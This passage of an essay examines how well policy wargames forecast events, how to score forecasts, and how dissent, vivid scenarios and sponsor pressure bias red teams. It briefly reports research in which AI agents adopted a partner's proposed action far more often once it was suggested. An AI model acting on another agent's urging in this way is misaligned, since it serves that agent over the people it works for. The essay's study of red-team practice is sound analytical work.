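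Some of the game's accurate predictions had little to do with how the teams played. The scenario had American marines going to Vietnam in February 1965, and the first combat units landed in March. The scenario closely followed current events, however, and blue's opening moves resembled existing contingency plans. The main finding also depended on the control team's rulings on what the bombing achieved. The game can't show whether the short, overwhelming campaign that General Curtis LeMay wanted would have done better.

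The Pentagon ran four or five such games a year. At that rate, it would run 40 or 50 in a decade, and some would match later events by luck. We can't conclude from Sigma II-64 that games predict well without knowing how the others did.

### The 2024 games and what followed

Participants in the Democracy Futures Project published accounts of their games before the November 2024 election, so readers can compare those accounts with Trump's first year back in office.

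| In the games | In 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| The president fires inspectors general | Trump fired more than a dozen in January |
| The president fires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for asking too many questions | Trump dismissed the chairman in February, but did not give that reason |
| The president invokes the Insurrection Act on Inauguration Day, amid mass protests | This did not happen; in June, Trump took control of California's National Guard under a different law |
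| A judge dismisses a challenge to the use of troops | Judges blocked some deployments, and in December the Supreme Court declined to lift the block on one in Illinois |
| Mass detention founders for lack of money | In July, Congress approved about $45 billion for immigration detention |

The dismissals are the clearest matches, but the organisers had told red to base its moves on Trump's stated plans, so someone who had only read those plans might also have predicted a purge of officials. The play added the responses of courts, Congress and the armed forces, and its record on these is mixed. The difference over money may come from the set-up. For example, blue controlled the House of Representatives in the Inauguration Day game, whereas Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025.

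The five rows were chosen with hindsight, so they don't measure how accurate the games were. Scoring the games would require listing every move and response from all five and having judges who had not read about them decide which came true. The project's central finding would still be hard to score, because Gellman didn't say how many lost court cases or restored officials would count against the president's "structural advantage". The organisers meant to test safeguards, not to forecast, so the lack of a score isn't a fault in their work, but it does limit what anyone can now claim for the games.

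### A prediction that can't miss

Seger makes a stronger claim for the workshops on epistemic security. Discussing the 2025 workshops, Seger writes that similar approaches "have previously been predictive" and says they anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots.

The timing partly supports Seger. CSER's scenario work dates to 2018, and its scenarios included a global health crisis and xenophobic ethnic cleansing. But the report by Seger and colleagues came out in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. "Communication failures" is also broad enough to fit almost any pandemic, and the Southport riot was far from ethnic cleansing. The other four scenarios included an economic collapse and a population that can no longer tell truth from fiction. Seger doesn't say whether those four count as failed predictions, as warnings that could still come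 true, or as neither.

Seger's comment on the bank-run scenario has the same problem. Seger argues that if such a bank run has not happened yet, "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned". That may be true, but it would be equally true after ten years without one, so no evidence could count against it.

Organisers who want credit for foresight could ask each player to write down a probability before the policy takes effect. The question needs a date and a threshold, such as whether landlords will put more than 5% of the city's registered flats in relatives' names within a year. If *p* is the probability a player gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the player's penalty (called the Brier score) is

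(*p* − *o*)²

If the event happens, a player who said 80% scores 0.04 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a team's forecasts add nothing if their average score is higher than that.

A simple rule can outperform a model. Le and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which bills would pass, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. A model given the text of each bill scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86.

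The red team's predictions are hard to score when officials act on them. If the team predicts that landlords will use relatives' names and the city closes the loophole in response, the prediction won't come true. Players can make predictions conditional ("if the city leaves the rule as it is"), and organisers can score only the cases where the condition holds. The scores then cover only the weaknesses officials chose not to fix, which are probably the less serious ones.

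### Players who agree with each other

Bias can enter a game long before anyone scores it, because like-minded players tend to see the same weaknesses and find the same outcomes believable. Experiments suggest that assigning someone to disagree is a weak substitute for including players who actually disagree.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants who favoured low compensation for an injured person discussed the case by computer with what seemed to be three other people, whose messages the researchers had scripted. In some groups, a member argued for high compensation out of apparent conviction. In others, a member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter considered both sides,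 while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts defending the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to believe the assigned position, one was known to reject it, and the third's real opinion was unknown. Sincere dissent led participants to produce more and better solutions to a management problem than any of the three. Assigning someone to disagree apparently made the dissent less useful, even when participants knew that person believed the assigned position.

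*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a similar result with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

An assigned critic may still be better than none. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Mixed opinions and a devil's advocate may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both were less likely to persist with a losing investment.

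Nemeth extends these doubts to red-teaming, as another form of role-played dissent. This seems only partly right. The experiments measured how critics affected other people's thinking, but a red team also produces attacks, and an attack such as registering a flat in a cousin's name works whether or not the player believes in landlords' rights. Sincerity probably matters more afterwards, when the blue team decides whether to take the attack seriously, because it can dismiss a colleague who was "only playing red" more easily than a landlord who thinks the limit is unfair.

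Organisers should therefore change the red players between sessions and recruit some people who really oppose the policy. But opponents who accept the council's invitation may be unusually moderate, or may save their best ideas for later use. AI players are a doubtful source of variety. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a game about a US-China crisis. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their actions, and their discussions had a "farcical harmony". Newer models may respond better to such descriptions, and organisers can check this in a trial run.

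### Vivid scenarios and suggested moves

Each detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less likely, as in the six-step bank run. Players who spend a day acting out that scenario, with invented headlines and a failing bank, may leave thinking a run is more probable than they did before the game, even though they have seen no new evidence about banks.

The organisers can measure how much the game changes players' estimates by asking for probabilities before and after play. If the average rises from 5% to 30%, they should ask what the players learned. A player might answer that the Bank of England has only six officials for the job, which is a good reason to change an estimate, or only that the game felt real, which isn't. The method can't separate the two perfectly, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already feel. Having someone write an equally detailed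 story in which the policy works also helps, though organisers with only one day will be tempted to skip it because it is duller.

Scenarios can also give players ideas they would not have had on their own. Le and colleagues replayed 121 proposals that AI agents had accepted from a partner. The agents took the proposed action 5.8% of the time when nobody suggested it, 35.5% when the partner argued for it, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed it as an available option. People may be less suggestible, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising similarly risked planting the idea of cheating when they asked treaty partners whether they wanted to cheat.

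Organisers can reduce the problem by letting the red team write its own moves before showing it any list. The log should record who first mentioned each move. The red team may miss something important, so the organisers can offer their own ideas in a later round and report those results separately.

### Sponsors who want a result

A sponsor can bias a game without falsifying anything, by choosing who plays, what they may attack and when they stop. *Organization Matters*, the interview study in which a tester's boss hinted that the blue team had better win, gives several examples of this. All 17 interviewees worked in or near the testing of generative AI in China, so the study can't show how common such pressure is in policy games. But the motives it describes would exist in a ministry too.

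One tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. But when the attacks exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't repair, the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, and it takes some courage for an intern to tell a senior engineer that the design is wrong.

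Pressure can also narrow what a red team tests. One interviewee tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand listed sensitive terms. A red team that only works through a list like this can report success while missing every problem that isn't on it.

*Organization Matters* recommends bringing in the red team early, while changes are still easy to make and managers have less to lose. For a policy, that means before a minister announces it. The drawback is that the red and blue teams then spend months working together. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model become less creative and look for flaws where the developers would expect them. A ministry could use one red team during drafting and a new one for the final test, if it can afford both.

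Stopping rules also need protection from interference. Organisers can agree in writing that only the control team may halt an attack or restrict the red team, and that it must log the reason, as Millennium Challenge 2002 suggests it should. This makes open interference harder to hide, but the log would not record an informal hint from a boss. Asking red players anonymously afterwards whether anyone had encouraged them to hold back might reveal some of these hints.

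An outside red team that reports to someone other than the policy's owner has less reason to go easy on the policy. But it still depends on someone for its next contract, and it will know less about how the office works. Publishing the full results would let others judge whether the team was too gentle. However, when the exercise has exposed weaknesses that haven't been fixed, as in the Swedish trials, officials have a legitimate reason to keep the details private, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the secrecy is meant to protect the public or the officials.
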